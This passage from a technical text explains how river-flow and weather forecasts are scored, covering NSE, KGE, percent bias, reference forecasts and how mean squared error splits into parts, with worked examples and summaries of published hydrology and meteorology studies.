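Ruzzante and colleagues looked for this pattern in published simulations from eleven models of physical processes, six neural networks and one hybrid. They called a river highly seasonal if seasonality accounted for more than half of its variance. All 18 models had a higher median NSE on the highly seasonal rivers than on the rest, but 16 scored lower on the highly seasonal rivers for the year-to-year part. The exceptions were the global flood model GloFAS, whose median was near zero on both groups of rivers,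 and a model of western North America.

They also compared 41 yearly quantities, such as the mean flow of each month and the lowest flow of the year, by correlating the ranks of the simulated and observed values across years. The correlation was lower on the highly seasonal rivers for 80 percent of the pairings of a model with a quantity, and significantly lower (at p = 0.05) for 63 percent. For the monthly flows from November to April, correlations were close to 1 on the less seasonal rivers but below 0.5 for some models on the highly seasonal ones. The findings held when they moved the dividing line from 0.5 to 0.4 or 0.6.

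Part of the gap may come from how the scores are calculated. On a highly seasonal river, differences between years make up less of the variance, and a given error lowers NSE more when it is divided by a smaller variance. A rank correlation also falls when the real differences between years are small compared with the model's errors. Ruzzante and colleagues accept that year-to-year changes are probably easier to simulate where there are more of them. They also suspect other causes, including glacier changes that models leave out and sparse weather stations in remote regions, but they did not test these. Calibrating one model on many rivers at once may favour the less seasonal ones, but this cannot fully explain the gap because six of the models were fitted to each river separately.

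A high NSE on a monsoon or snowmelt river is weak evidence that the model can distinguish a dry year from a wet one. This matters most in studies of climate change and long droughts.

### Rainfall as the reference

Where storms rather than seasons drive the flow, the calendar-day average is too weak to be useful. For such rivers Schaefli and Gupta build a reference from the rainfall. Much of the rise and fall in a simulated hydrograph comes straight from the rain that the modeller fed in, so two lines that go up and down together prove little about the model. Their reference takes three steps:

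1. Multiply each day's rainfall by the runoff ratio, which is the river's mean flow divided by the mean rainfall, so that the total volume is right.
2. Delay the result by the number of days that gives the smallest MSE.
3. Smooth it with a moving average, using the window that gives the highest correlation with the observed flow.

They tried this on the Leaf River in Mississippi, with a five-parameter model calibrated on data from 1948, and on the Rietholzbach, a Swiss stream, with a different model.

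| River and period | NSE of the model | NSE of smoothed rainfall | Skill of the model against smoothed rainfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf River, 1948 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Leaf River, 1978 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Rietholzbach, 1987–2000 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.85 |

The NSE is the same in every row. On the Rietholzbach, rainfall alone explained little and the model accounted for almost all of the score, while on the Leaf River in 1978 rainfall alone already reached 0.71.

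Schaefli and Gupta conclude that the Leaf River model did considerably worse in 1978 than in 1948. The figures show more directly that the model improved less on the reference in 1978. The comparison is also biased against the model, because the reference was evidently refitted to each year while the model kept its 1948 parameters. The reference has a two-day delay and a four-day window in 1948, but a one-day delay and a five-day window in 1978.

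The smoothing step also matters. Rainfall that is only scaled and delayed has an NSE of −0.90 on the Leaf River in 1948, because rainfall is much spikier than the river's flow. Against that weaker reference, the model's skill is 0.93 in 1948 and 0.90 in 1978, so the difference between the years almost disappears.

### Persistence and lead time

A forecaster who has the latest gauge reading can use persistence, which carries the last observed value forward. Its accuracy depends on the autocorrelation r, the correlation between flows that are one lead time apart. If the mean and variance of the flow are steady, the MSE of persistence is 2(1 − r) times the variance, so:

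NSE of persistence = 2r − 1

Persistence therefore beats the mean only when r is above 0.5. A large river that changes slowly may have an r of 0.95 from one day to the next, which gives persistence an NSE of 0.90. A one-day forecast with an NSE of 0.88 would look good on such a river but be less accurate than repeating yesterday's reading.

Persistence does badly on the ten-day flood, with an NSE of 0.09. This is the same value as in the earlier example of misaligned dates, because a one-day persistence forecast is the same series as a perfect forecast dated one day late. It missed all of the rise between days 4 and 5, when the river more than doubled. Forecast A has a skill of 0.87 against persistence, close to its NSE of 0.88 on the same nine days.

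A stronger reference combines the mean and persistence by forecasting the mean plus r times the last observed value's deviation from the mean. Its NSE is r², which is never below the mean's score of 0 or persistence's score of 2r − 1. At r = 0.5, for example, persistence scores 0 and the mixture 0.25. According to *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, meteorologists had known for decades that such a mixture is more accurate, but this had hardly affected how they chose references.

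The best reference also changes with the lead time. *Selecting reference streamflow forecasts to demonstrate the performance of NWP-forced streamflow forecasts* (Bennett, Robertson and colleagues, 2013) tested four references on two Australian rivers, up to nine days ahead. Persistence beat the observed mean for three days on the Cotter River but for less than one day on the South Esk. The calendar-day average was among the poorest references even at long lead times, when the latest gauge reading should matter least. It was far too low because the years used to calculate it included the Millennium Drought, one of the driest periods on record in south-east Australia, while the test period was wet.

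The most accurate reference in the study was a hydrological model that started from the current state of the catchment. Bennett and colleagues ran it with 100 nine-day rainfall sequences from around the same date in past years and used the mean of the 100 results to calculate NSE. This reference was about as accurate as persistence for the first day or two and clearly more accurate afterwards. It needed a step that corrects the model toward the latest gauge readings. Without that correction, the model was less accurate than persistence on the Cotter River for up to a day ahead, even when run with the rain that actually fell.

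The forecasting system being judged beat all four references at every lead time. Comparing it with persistence alone would have overstated the skill of its long-range forecasts. Two rivers are a small sample, but *How do I know if my forecasts are better?*, a study of the European Flood Awareness System, supports the same conclusion. Its best reference was also a hydrological model, driven by the latest weather observations, and it recommends different references for different lead times and for rising and falling flows.

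### How often simple references win

The US National Water Model produces forecasts for about 3.4 million stretches of river. *Benchmarking large-domain model performance under sampling uncertainty* (Gründemann, Knoben and colleagues, 2026) compares its simulations with 17 simple references in about 4,900 catchments. The references include calendar-day averages, rainfall scaled by the runoff ratio and the smoothed rainfall of Schaefli and Gupta. The researchers built the references from at most five years of data, the same period the model's developers had used for calibration, and tested both the model and the references on the remaining years back to 1980.

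The model had a higher NSE than the best simple reference in 79 percent of the catchments used to calibrate it, and in 63 percent of the others, where it borrows its parameters from elsewhere. The figures were lower for KGE, the score its developers had calibrated it on, at about 70 and 50 percent. The model also did worse than the reference in some catchments where its own scores were not low.

The comparison favours the references in two ways. In each catchment, the model was compared with whichever of the 17 references did best in the test years, and nobody could have known beforehand which that would be. The researchers also averaged the model's hourly output to days, although its main use is to predict flood peaks in catchments that respond within hours. Even so, a reference that takes almost no computation did better than the model in more than a third of the catchments without local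 calibration.

An uncalibrated hydrological model can also serve as a reference. Seibert, Vis and Pool (2026), in *Setting the Bar*, run a simple rainfall-runoff model with 1,000 random sets of parameters and average the simulated flows. The score of that average is their lower benchmark. Uncalibrated simulations can reach an NSE of 0.8 or more in humid or snowy catchments. For an upper benchmark, they calibrate the same model to the river and take its best score. An NSE of 0.85 is unimpressive for a new model if the two benchmarks are 0.80 and 0.90, but very good if they are 0.30 and 0.86. The upper benchmark is a calibration score, however, so a model scored on a separate test period will tend to fall short of it.

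### Scoring part of a record

NSE compares a model with the mean of the observations it is calculated on, so the reference changes with the period chosen. *The divide and measure nonconformity* (Klotz, Gauch and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model scores 0.77 over a quiet period and 0.75 over a following period with a large flood, but 0.80 over the two together.

To see why, let E₁ and E₂ be the sums of squared errors in the two periods, and S₁ and S₂ the sums of squared distances of the observations from the mean of their own period. Over the whole record, the distances run from the common mean instead, which adds a further amount B:

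NSE of the whole = 1 − (E₁ + E₂) / (S₁ + S₂ + B)

B is the sum, over the two periods, of the number of days in the period times the squared difference between its mean and the common mean. If the two means are equal, B is zero and the overall NSE is the average of the two periods' scores, weighted by S₁ and S₂. If they differ, B makes the denominator larger and the overall NSE higher. The overall NSE can therefore never be below the lower of the two scores, but it can be above the higher one, and a large enough B brings it close to 1.

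Forecast A of the ten-day flood shows the effect. On days 1 to 4 the observed mean is 12 m³/s, E is 7 and S is 24, so the NSE is 0.708. On days 5 to 10 the mean is 22 m³/s, E is 104 and S is 704, so the NSE is 0.852. The difference between the means adds a B of 240 to the two values of S, so the NSE over all ten days is 1 − 111/968, or 0.885.

Scoring part of a record against its own mean can make a model look as if it is failing when it is not. On one arid river, Klotz and colleagues found an overall NSE above 0.7, but four individual years scored below 0, two of them below −0.5. In such years the flow varied so little that the year's mean was an extremely good forecast. Splitting a record into low and high flows, or dry and wet seasons, has the same effect. Random splits are less affected because random subsets have similar means.

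Their remedy is to divide the MSE of every part by the variance of the observations in one fixed reference period. They suggest the calibration period, which does not change when new data arrive. Every part then has the same denominator, so the score for the whole is the average of the parts' scores, weighted by their number of days, and lies between them. A reference forecast that the modeller fixes beforehand, such as a calendar-day average from the calibration years, also solves the problem, because the skill of the whole is then an average of the parts' skills, weighted by the reference's squared errors. The table applies both remedies to forecast A, using the ten days as the reference period.

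| Score for forecast A | Days 1–4 | Days 5–10 | All ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary NSE | 0.708 | 0.852 | 0.885 |
| 1 − MSE / fixed variance of 96.8 | 0.982 | 0.821 | 0.885 |
| Skill against a fixed forecast of 18 m³/s | 0.958 | 0.870 | 0.885 |

Fixed denominators reverse the ranking of the two periods. The errors on days 1 to 4 are small in m³/s but large compared with the slight changes in flow on those days. For this reason, Klotz and colleagues do not offer their version as a replacement for NSE. On the arid river, the year with the lowest score under a fixed reference period, −0.5, had an ordinary NSE above 0. The simulation was probably poor that year, and highly variable flow probably kept the ordinary NSE from showing it.

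### Choosing a reference

A modeller can choose a reference in the following order.

1. List what the user would have known without the model. For a simulation this is the weather and the flows of other years. For a forecast it also includes the latest gauge reading.
2. Pick two or three candidates that suit the river and the lead time. The calendar-day average suits strong seasons, and delayed, smoothed rainfall suits rivers driven by storms. Persistence, or its mixture with the mean, suits forecasts for the next day or two. For longer lead times, a hydrological model run on rainfall from past years is the hardest to beat, if one is available.
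3. Build the candidates from the calibration years only, and keep the one with the smallest MSE there. Choosing after seeing the test years gives the reference an unfair advantage.
4. Compare the mean flow of the calibration years with that of the test years. If a drought or a wet spell separates them, a reference made from past averages will be biased and too easy to beat, so add one that uses current rainfall or gauge readings.
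5. Score the model and the reference on exactly the same time steps, and publish the NSE of both as well as the skill, so that readers can check the calculation.
6. Use the same reference for every season, year or flow range that the study reports separately.
7. If the purpose is to predict changes from one year to the next, score yearly values as well. The calendar-day average is the same every year, so a model can have high skill against it by simulating individual storms well while still missing the difference between wet and dry years.

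## Separating bias, timing and variability in an error

A well-chosen reference helps a modeller judge whether a score is good, but the score still doesn't show what to fix. Forecast A of the ten-day flood has an RMSE of 3.33 m³/s and an NSE of 0.885. One can construct three other forecasts of the same flood with exactly these scores but only one fault each. Three numbers describe the faults: r is the correlation between forecast and observed flows, α is the standard deviation of the forecasts divided by that of the observations, and β is the mean error divided by the standard deviation of the observations. A perfect forecast has r = 1, α = 1 and β = 0.

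| Fault | r | α | β | PBIAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.33 m³/s too high every day | 1 | 1 | 0.34 | +18.5% |
| Rises and falls a third too small | 1 | 0.66 | 0 | 0% |
| Right mean and spread, imperfect match from day to day | 0.94 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Subtracting a constant would make the first forecast perfect, and stretching the second around its mean would make it perfect too. No correction of this kind would fix the third, so its modeller would have to check the rainfall data or how the model moves water to the gauge. PBIAS detects only the first error.

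### Splitting the squared error

Gupta, Kling and colleagues (2009), in *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria*, reworked an older split by Murphy to get these three numbers out of NSE. The derivation starts by writing each error in terms of the means of the two series, f̄ for the forecasts and ō for the observations:

f − o = (f − f̄) − (o − ō) + (f̄ − ō)

Squaring this and averaging over all time steps gives the MSE. The cross terms that contain the last bracket disappear, because deviations from a mean average to zero. The average product of the other two brackets is the covariance, which equals r times the two standard deviations, σf and σo. This leaves:

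MSE = σf² + σo² − 2rσfσo + (f̄ − ō)²

Dividing by the variance of the observations, σo², and subtracting the result from 1 gives:

NSE = 2αr − α² − β²

Forecast A has a standard deviation of 7.25 m³/s, compared with 9.84 m³/s for the observations, so α is 0.74. The correlation is 0.97. The mean error is −0.7 m³/s, so β is −0.07. With one more decimal place, the formula gives 2 × 0.737 × 0.972 − 0.543 − 0.005 = 0.885, the same as the direct calculation.

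The MSE also splits into three parts that are never negative, so each part's share of the total has a clear meaning:

MSE = 2σfσo(1 − r) + (σf − σo)² + (f̄ − ō)²

| Forecast | Correlation part | Variability part | Bias part | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.93 | 6.68 | 0.49 | 11.10 |
| B | 7.86 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 8.10 |

About 60 percent of A's MSE comes from too little variability, mainly because the forecast flattened the peak. Almost all of B's comes from imperfect correlation, because the forecast was too high while the river rose and too low while it fell. The RMSE values, 3.33 and 2.85, do not show that the forecasts need different corrections.

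### Forecasts that vary too little

Completing the square in the NSE formula gives a version that is easier to read:

NSE = r² − (α − r)² − β²

For a given correlation, NSE is highest when α equals r, so the NSE-maximising forecast varies less than the river whenever r is below 1. With r = 0.7 and no bias, a forecast with realistic variability (α = 1) has an NSE of 0.40, while one with 30 percent less variability has 0.49. The gap is (1 − r)², so realistic variability lowers NSE more when the correlation is weaker, by 0.01 at r = 0.9 and by 0.25 at r = 0.5. Persistence, which varies as much as the river, scores lower than its mixture with the mean by the same amount.

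Gupta and colleagues tested whether tuning a model for NSE makes its simulated flow vary too little in practice. In each of 49 Austrian catchments, they fitted a simple rainfall-runoff model to five years of daily flow, once for the highest NSE and once for the highest KGE, a score that peaks at α = 1. Tuning for NSE brought α within 10 percent of 1 in only 18 percent of the catchments. Tuning for KGE did so in all of them, with almost the same correlations and only slightly lower NSE. In the three test years, the flows simulated by the NSE-tuned models still varied too little.

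In a few catchments, all three components improved but NSE went down. The table shows two of these catchments, with bias given as mean simulated flow divided by mean observed flow.

| River | Tuned to | r | α | Ratio of means | NSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zaya | NSE | 0.714 | 0.871 | 1.019 | 0.484 |
| Zaya | KGE | 0.733 | 1.026 | 1.001 | 0.452 |
| Glan | NSE | 0.888 | 0.912 | 1.028 | 0.786 |
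| Glan | KGE | 0.889 | 1.002 | 1.007 | 0.776 |

How much the damping matters depends on how people use the forecast. If α equals r and there is no bias, the straight line that best predicts observed flow from forecast flow has a slope of 1, so a user who takes the forecast at face value is right on average. The line that predicts forecast flow from observed flow has a slope of rα, which here equals r². With r = 0.9, a flood that peaks 50 m³/s above the river's mean appears in the forecast, on average, at only about 40 m³/s above it. For a model of the Pitten River tuned to NSE, Gupta and colleagues found slopes of 0.96 and 0.77, respectively. The slope of 0.96 suggests an unbiased forecast, although the model clearly tended to underestimate the highest peaks.

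Raising α to 1 would reduce this shortfall but not remove it. The slope would rise from 0.81 to 0.90 in the example, so the forecast for the flood would average 45 m³/s above the mean. Any forecast with realistic variability and an r below 1 will underforecast observed floods to some extent, because picking the days when the river was highest also picks days when the forecast happened to be too low.

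*Ranked Right, Sized Wrong* sorts days both by observed flow and by forecast flow to assess a neural network for river flow, trained on an NSE-type loss and tested in 269 catchments in western Canada. On the tenth of days with the highest observed flow, the forecasts were too low by an average of 1.30 mm per day, as a depth of water over the catchment. On the tenth with the highest forecast flow, they were too low by only 0.25 mm per day. Most of the apparent bias thus depended on how the days were sorted. The low forecasts on days of high observed flow are still a problem for anyone who needs warning of the largest floods.

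### Smooth forecasts from neural networks

Weather forecasting offers clearer evidence that training on squared error causes the damping, because researchers have changed a model's training target and nothing else. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, applied the same algebra to maps of temperature, wind and pressure. They split each map into waves of different lengths and compared the forecast with the observed atmosphere at each length. Short waves are harder to predict, so their correlation is lower and damping them minimises squared error. While a coarse version of GraphCast, a Google DeepMind neural network, was training on squared error, the ratio of forecast to observed amplitude for 400-kilometre waves stayed close to their correlation, as the formula predicts.

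In the additive split, the correlation part is 2σfσo(1 − r), so a model can reduce it by reducing its own variability, σf. Subich and colleagues removed this advantage by replacing σfσo with the larger of the two variances at each wavelength, and continued training the full-resolution GraphCast with the new target. The original model's five-day forecasts had lost a quarter of the variance at wavelengths of about 1,250 kilometres. The retrained model had no such loss at short wavelengths, and its long forecasts were realistic down to about 160 kilometres, where they varied too much. Because the first length marks too little variability and the second too much, the eightfold ratio between them somewhat overstates the improvement.

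The retrained model also forecast tropical cyclones better. In forecasts for the summer of 2022, the original GraphCast made storms too weak, and more so at longer lead times. The retrained version kept them about as strong as in the weather analyses used to start the forecasts, and it located them as well as the original did.

*FastNet* (2025) compares fine-tuning another weather model on squared error with fine-tuning it on a loss of this kind. RMSE was only a few percent higher with the latter loss. Forecasts from the model tuned on squared error became blurrier with lead time.

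Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, found the same pattern across ten weather models. The seven trained on squared error all lost small-scale variability as lead time grew. They had typically lost half of it at wavelengths of about 500 kilometres by day 5, and at about 1,300 kilometres by day 15. The three trained on other targets largely kept theirs. The ten models also differ in design and data, so the comparison is weaker evidence about the cause than the GraphCast experiment.

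A different target does not always help, however. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) reports that two scores for probabilistic forecasts, which rate a whole set of possible outcomes, also constrained small-scale variability poorly when they treated all scales together. Adding separate terms for different scales constrained it substantially better.

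Damping also complicates comparisons between models. *Learning to Advect* (2026) reports that weather models that lose variability at long lead times can still have a favourable RMSE. Two of the models it examined, Baguan and FuXi, became much smoother after about day 5. Anyone ranking models by RMSE should therefore also report α for each lead time.

### Bias on steady and variable rivers

Bias lowers NSE by β², where β is the relative bias (PBIAS divided by 100) divided by the coefficient of variation of the observed flow (its standard deviation divided by its mean). The same percent bias therefore lowers NSE more on a steady river than on a flashy one. Suppose a forecast is perfect except for a constant offset that makes the total volume 25 percent too high. On a flashy river whose standard deviation is twice its mean, β is 0.125 and the bias lowers NSE by 0.016. On a steady river whose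 standard deviation is 0.3 times its mean, β is 0.83 and the same bias lowers NSE by 0.69.

Knoben, Freer and Woods (2019) made the same point in *Inherent benchmark or not?*. They took observed flows from three American catchments, added a constant to each record, and scored the result as if it were a simulation.

| Coefficient of variation | Added bias | NSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | +39% | −0.95 |
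| 2.06 | +40% | 0.96 |
| 5.00 | +97% | 0.96 |

In the last row, the simulated river carries almost twice as much water as the real one, yet its NSE is one that most hydrologists would call excellent. This is the main reason to report PBIAS next to NSE. Calibrating for NSE on a variable river also does little to correct errors in the water balance. In the Austrian experiment, 16 percent of the NSE-tuned models had a bias of more than 10 percent in the calibration period, while none of the KGE-tuned models did. In the test period, the NSE-tuned models were only slightly worse on bias than the KGE-tuned ones, so part of the KGE advantage did not carry over to new data.

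### Errors that cancel in percent bias

Forecast B's PBIAS of −1.7 percent over the ten-day flood combines errors that partly cancel. Its volume was 25 percent too high on days 1 to 4 and 11 percent too low on days 5 to 10. The overall PBIAS is the average of these two errors, weighted by the observed volume in each part. Errors also cancel when a snowmelt model releases its water a month early. If the river carries 100 m³/s in May and 200 in June, and the model gives 200 and 100, its PBIAS is almost zero over the two months, but +100 percent for May and −50 percent for June.

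Calculating PBIAS separately for each season, or for high and low flows, can show errors that partly cancel in the overall figure. Forecast A was 13 percent too low on the three days with the highest observed flow and 6 percent too high on the other seven, but its overall PBIAS was −3.9 percent. Underestimating high flows and overestimating low ones is typical of a forecast with a low α.

*Daily streamflow performance benchmark defined by the standard statistical suite (v1.0)* (Towler, Foks and colleagues, 2022) does something similar for the US National Water Model. It reports the overall percent bias together with the biases in the high-flow and low-flow segments of the flow duration curve, which lists all flows from largest to smallest without their dates. The method sorts the simulated and observed flows separately, so a forecast with realistic variability does not look biased merely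 because its floods fall on the wrong days. For the same reason, the method would not detect the early snowmelt, so it is worth splitting by season as well.

### The Kling-Gupta efficiency

Gupta and colleagues proposed a score that gives correlation, variability and bias equal weight. It measures bias by the ratio of the mean forecast to the mean observation:

KGE = 1 − √((r − 1)² + (α − 1)² + (f̄/ō − 1)²)

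The expression under the root is the squared distance of the forecast from the ideal point, where all three numbers are 1. (Papers on KGE usually write this ratio of means as β, and the normalised mean error of the NSE formula as βn.) Forecast A has a KGE of 0.73 and forecast B 0.94. This gap is much wider than the one between their NSE values because A's main fault is too little variability. The three artificial forecasts all had an NSE of 0.885, but their KGE is 0.81 for the offset, 0.66 for the damped flows and 0.94 for the imperfect correlation.

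Tuning a model to KGE removes the incentive to damp its forecasts, because the score is highest at α = 1 at any correlation. KGE also weights percent bias equally on steady and variable rivers. Gupta and colleagues presented KGE as an illustration of what is wrong with squared error, and wrote that many other scores would be just as sensible. Hydrologists still adopted it widely, and two misreadings followed.

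Knoben and colleagues calculated that a forecast repeating the observed mean every day has a KGE of 1 − √2, or about −0.41. Its α is 0 and its ratio of means is 1, and they set its correlation to 0 because correlation is undefined for a constant. Several studies had treated KGE = 0 as the dividing line, as it is for NSE, and so had labelled some models failures even though they were more accurate than the mean. Other familiar NSE thresholds do not transfer to KGE either. The three biased records in the table above have KGE values of 0.61, 0.60 and 0.03, which is nearly the reverse of their order by NSE.

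Many papers now report both NSE and KGE. In *AIFL*, Taccari, Tazi and colleagues (2026) describe a global river model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Over about 2,000 test catchments, its median NSE is 0.53 and its median on a modified KGE, which compares coefficients of variation instead of standard deviations, is 0.66. A reader who saw only the 0.66 and read it as an NSE would overrate the model.

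A higher KGE also does not always mean smaller errors. Cinkus, Mazzilli and colleagues (2023), in *When best is the enemy of good*, simulated two floods in a row. One simulation was 25 percent too low in the first flood and perfect in the second. The other had the same error in the first flood but was 20 percent too high in the second. The second simulation is worse, but its excess in the second flood offset most of the shortfall in the first, so its ratio of means was 0.98 against 0.88, and its α was 1.01 against 0.89. Its correlation was only slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99. From these rounded figures, KGE is about 0.95 for the worse simulation and 0.84 for the better one. Six variants of KGE also scored the worse simulation higher.

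Adding an error on a day when the forecast was perfect always lowers NSE, because it raises the sum of squared errors. Any false gain in bias or variability comes with a larger loss in correlation. KGE weights the three components equally, and the same error can raise the KGE score.

Cinkus and colleagues also compared two models of the Unica springs in Slovenia over one year. They judged a neural network better than a simpler model that represents the catchment as connected water stores, although the simpler one had the higher KGE. This case is less clear-cut than the two floods. The network followed the observed flow more closely (r = 0.95 against 0.92), but it underestimated variability by 22 percent and water volume by 8 percent. The simpler model overestimated variability by 10 percent and had almost no bias. The researchers had chosen a simulation for its strongly offsetting errors,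 and they relied partly on expert judgement to compare the models.

A modeller can weight the three components of KGE. In the Unica case, the network scored better once the researchers multiplied the correlation term by 4. Gupta and colleagues had suggested such weights in 2009, but Cinkus and colleagues knew of only one study that had used them. Another option is the variant that Pool and colleagues proposed in *Evaluating model performance* (2018), which replaces the correlation with a rank correlation and α with a comparison of flow duration curves. The network also scored better on this variant in the Unica case, but the variant was among the six that failed on the two floods.

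### Keeping the MSE and splitting it

In *Mean squared error, deconstructed*, Hodson, Over and Foks (2021) argue against composite scores altogether. In their view, the components of a score like KGE may be interpretable, but the composite is not, and any choice of how to combine them is subjective. They would keep the MSE, which they call ideal for normally distributed data, and split it into parts that add up to the total, as in the table for forecasts A and B. This requires no choice of weights, because each part is the amount of squared error it contributes.

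One study demonstrated several ways of splitting the error at 1,021 US streamgages with three models, one of which rescales the flow at the nearest other gauge. The errors were calculated on the logarithms of the flows, according to the accompanying US Geological Survey data, *Mean squared logarithmic error in daily mean streamflow predictions* (2021). The survey later applied the method to the National Water Model.

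One of the splits separates bias, distribution and sequence. HyTEST's *D-Score Suite (v1) Benchmark*, a set of published code for these calculations, shows the steps:

1. Square the mean error to get the bias part.
2. Sort the forecasts and the observations separately, from smallest to largest, and subtract one list from the other. The variance of these differences is the distribution part, which measures whether the forecast has the right mix of high and low flows regardless of date.
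3. Subtract the distribution part from the variance of the ordinary errors. What remains is the sequence part, which comes from flows in the wrong order.

| Forecast | Bias | Distribution | Sequence | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 10.61 | 0 | 11.10 |
| B | 0.09 | 4.81 | 3.20 | 8.10 |

The code can also divide the MSE by season or by range of observed flow. When it splits the flow into four ranges, the highest contains the flood's three highest days, which account for 94 percent of forecast A's MSE but 22 percent of B's.

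Splitting the MSE does not change which forecast has the lowest total, so a modeller who calibrates to the total will still get damped flows. The split shows the damping, and the modeller then has to decide whether to accept a higher MSE to remove it. Splitting is therefore more useful for diagnosing a finished model than for choosing a calibration target.

Gupta and colleagues describe correlation as a measure of timing and shape, but the correlation part of the MSE can be above zero even when a forecast has no timing error. For forecast A it was 3.93. Its sequence part is zero because, for any two days, A never forecast the higher flow for the day when the river was lower. A's correlation is below 1 only because A flattened the peak more than the other days.

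## What the scores assume about the distribution of errors

The splits of the MSE and the formulas for RMSE, NSE and PBIAS hold for any two lists of numbers, and none of them contains a probability distribution. The flows of the ten-day flood are skewed, with seven days at 16 m³/s or less and a peak of 40 m³/s, but every score for forecasts A and B is still correct.

Ranking forecasts of the mean with these scores does not require normality, although people often say that the scores require normally distributed data. The errors, not the data, must be normal when a modeller uses a score to find the most likely model or reads RMSE as a margin of error.

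### Squared error and the most likely model

A modeller with several candidate models can ask which of them makes the observed flows most probable. Statisticians call this probability, treated as a function of the model, the likelihood. Calculating it takes an assumption about the errors. Suppose that the errors e are independent of one another and follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation σ at every time step. The probability density of one error is:

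p(e) = exp(−e² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π))

The densities of independent errors multiply, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log-likelihood = −n log(σ√(2π)) − Σe² / 2σ²

The forecasts affect the likelihood only through Σe², the sum of squared errors. Whatever the value of σ, the model with the smallest sum therefore has the highest likelihood, as well as the lowest RMSE and the highest NSE.

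Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, sets this derivation beside the matching one for the Laplace or double-exponential distribution, which has a sharper peak and thicker tails than the normal:

p(e) = exp(−|e| / b) / 2b

log-likelihood = −n log(2b) − Σ|e| / b

Here b is the average size of the errors. The forecasts now affect the likelihood only through Σ|e|, so the model with the highest likelihood is the one with the lowest MAE.

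If the spread is not constant, the same derivation leads to dividing each squared error by the variance for its own day. An error of 50 on a day when σ is 50 then counts no more than an error of 1 on a day when σ is 1, whereas plain MSE gives the larger error 2,500 times the weight. If the errors are correlated from day to day, the likelihood depends on the part of each error that the previous one did not predict. A week of errors of +5 then counts more like one lasting mistake than seven separate ones.

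The derivation of MSE as the ideal score requires normal errors, although Hodson and colleagues call it ideal for normally distributed data in *Mean squared error, deconstructed*. The flows of a snow-fed river that carries 5 m³/s all winter and 100 in June are far from normally distributed, yet a model of the river could have normal errors with the same small spread in both seasons. Conversely, daily temperatures may be close to normally distributed, while a forecast that is nearly exact except when it misses a cold front has errors with heavy tails. According to Hodson's review, normally distributed variables usually produce normally distributed errors.

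### The mean and the median as best forecasts

A forecaster may care less about which model is most likely than about which single number to issue. If the forecaster issues c for an uncertain flow Y with mean μ, the expected squared error is:

E(c − Y)² = variance of Y + (c − μ)²

The variance does not depend on c, so the best forecast is the mean. This is true of any distribution with a finite variance, however skewed.

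The median is the best forecast under absolute error. Raising the forecast slightly increases the error if the flow turns out lower than the forecast and reduces it if the flow turns out higher. Raising it therefore reduces the expected error until the two outcomes are equally likely.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) calls a score consistent for a quantity if forecasting that quantity minimises the expected score. Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median. RMSE therefore ranks forecasts of the mean fairly on skewed data, given a long enough record. NSE gives the same ranking on a single series, but *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss* shows that averaging it over many series changes the target quantity somewhat.

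Gneiting showed the danger of a mismatch between score and forecast using simulated daily prices of a volatile asset. One forecaster knew how the simulation worked and each day forecast the next day's true mean. An "optimist" forecast 5 every day and a "pessimist" 0.05. Over 100,000 days, the informed forecaster had the lowest MSE, at 5.07, compared with 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist had a slightly lower MAE than the informed forecaster, 0.96 against 0.97, although 0.05 was a useless forecast. The informed forecaster lost on MAE by forecasting the mean, because the prices were so skewed that the median was less than half the mean. A forecaster who issued the true median had an MAE of 0.86.

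A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the variable is normally distributed, is closer to river flow. Suppose the logarithm of each day's flow has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the forecaster knows nothing more about any particular day. The mean flow is then e^0.5, or about 1.65, and the median is 1.

| Forecast every day | PBIAS | RMSE | NSE | MAE | Days on which the forecast is too high |
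|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, 1.65 | 0% | 2.16 | 0 | 1.26 | 69% |
| Median, 1.00 | −39% | 2.26 | −0.09 | 1.13 | 50% |

Forecasting the median instead of the mean underestimates the total volume of water by 39 percent but raises RMSE by only 4 percent, because the squared bias adds just 0.42 to an MSE of 4.67. MAE favours the median, and by a wider margin than RMSE favours the mean, so a modeller who chose by MAE would pick a forecast unsuitable for planning how to fill a reservoir. The median does suit someone who wants forecasts to be too high as often as too low.

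*Variable transformations in consistent loss functions* (Tyralis and Papacharalampous, 2025) reviews a way to check which quantity a forecast represents. Forecasts of the mean have errors that average zero, so their PBIAS should be close to zero. Forecasts of the median should be at or above the observation half the time. In the table, the mean forecast passes only the PBIAS check, and the median forecast passes only the frequency check.

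Hodson, Over and colleagues (2022) write in *How to select an objective function using information theory* that treating a lower MSE as better also implicitly assumes normal errors, and that the further the errors depart from normal, the more likely a worse model is to have the lower MSE. This is a fair warning for short records, where a few floods can determine the MSE of a skewed series. As a general rule, it conflicts with Gneiting's result, which does not assume a particular distribution.

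A user whose losses grow with the square of the error should forecast the mean under any distribution, so the claim that optimising NSE or MSE minimises risk only when the errors are normal is too strong.

### RMSE as a margin of error

Chai and Draxler (2014) write in *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)?* that presenting an RMSE assumes that the errors are unbiased and normal. One common way of reading the RMSE does assume this. If the errors are unbiased and normal with a constant spread, about 68 percent of them are smaller in magnitude than the RMSE and about 95 percent are smaller than twice the RMSE. Chai and Draxler drew random errors from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. In every sample of 100 or more, the RMSE was within about 5 percent of 1, close enough to reconstruct the whole distribution from the RMSE alone. In five samples of four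 errors each, it ranged from 0.65 to 1.48.

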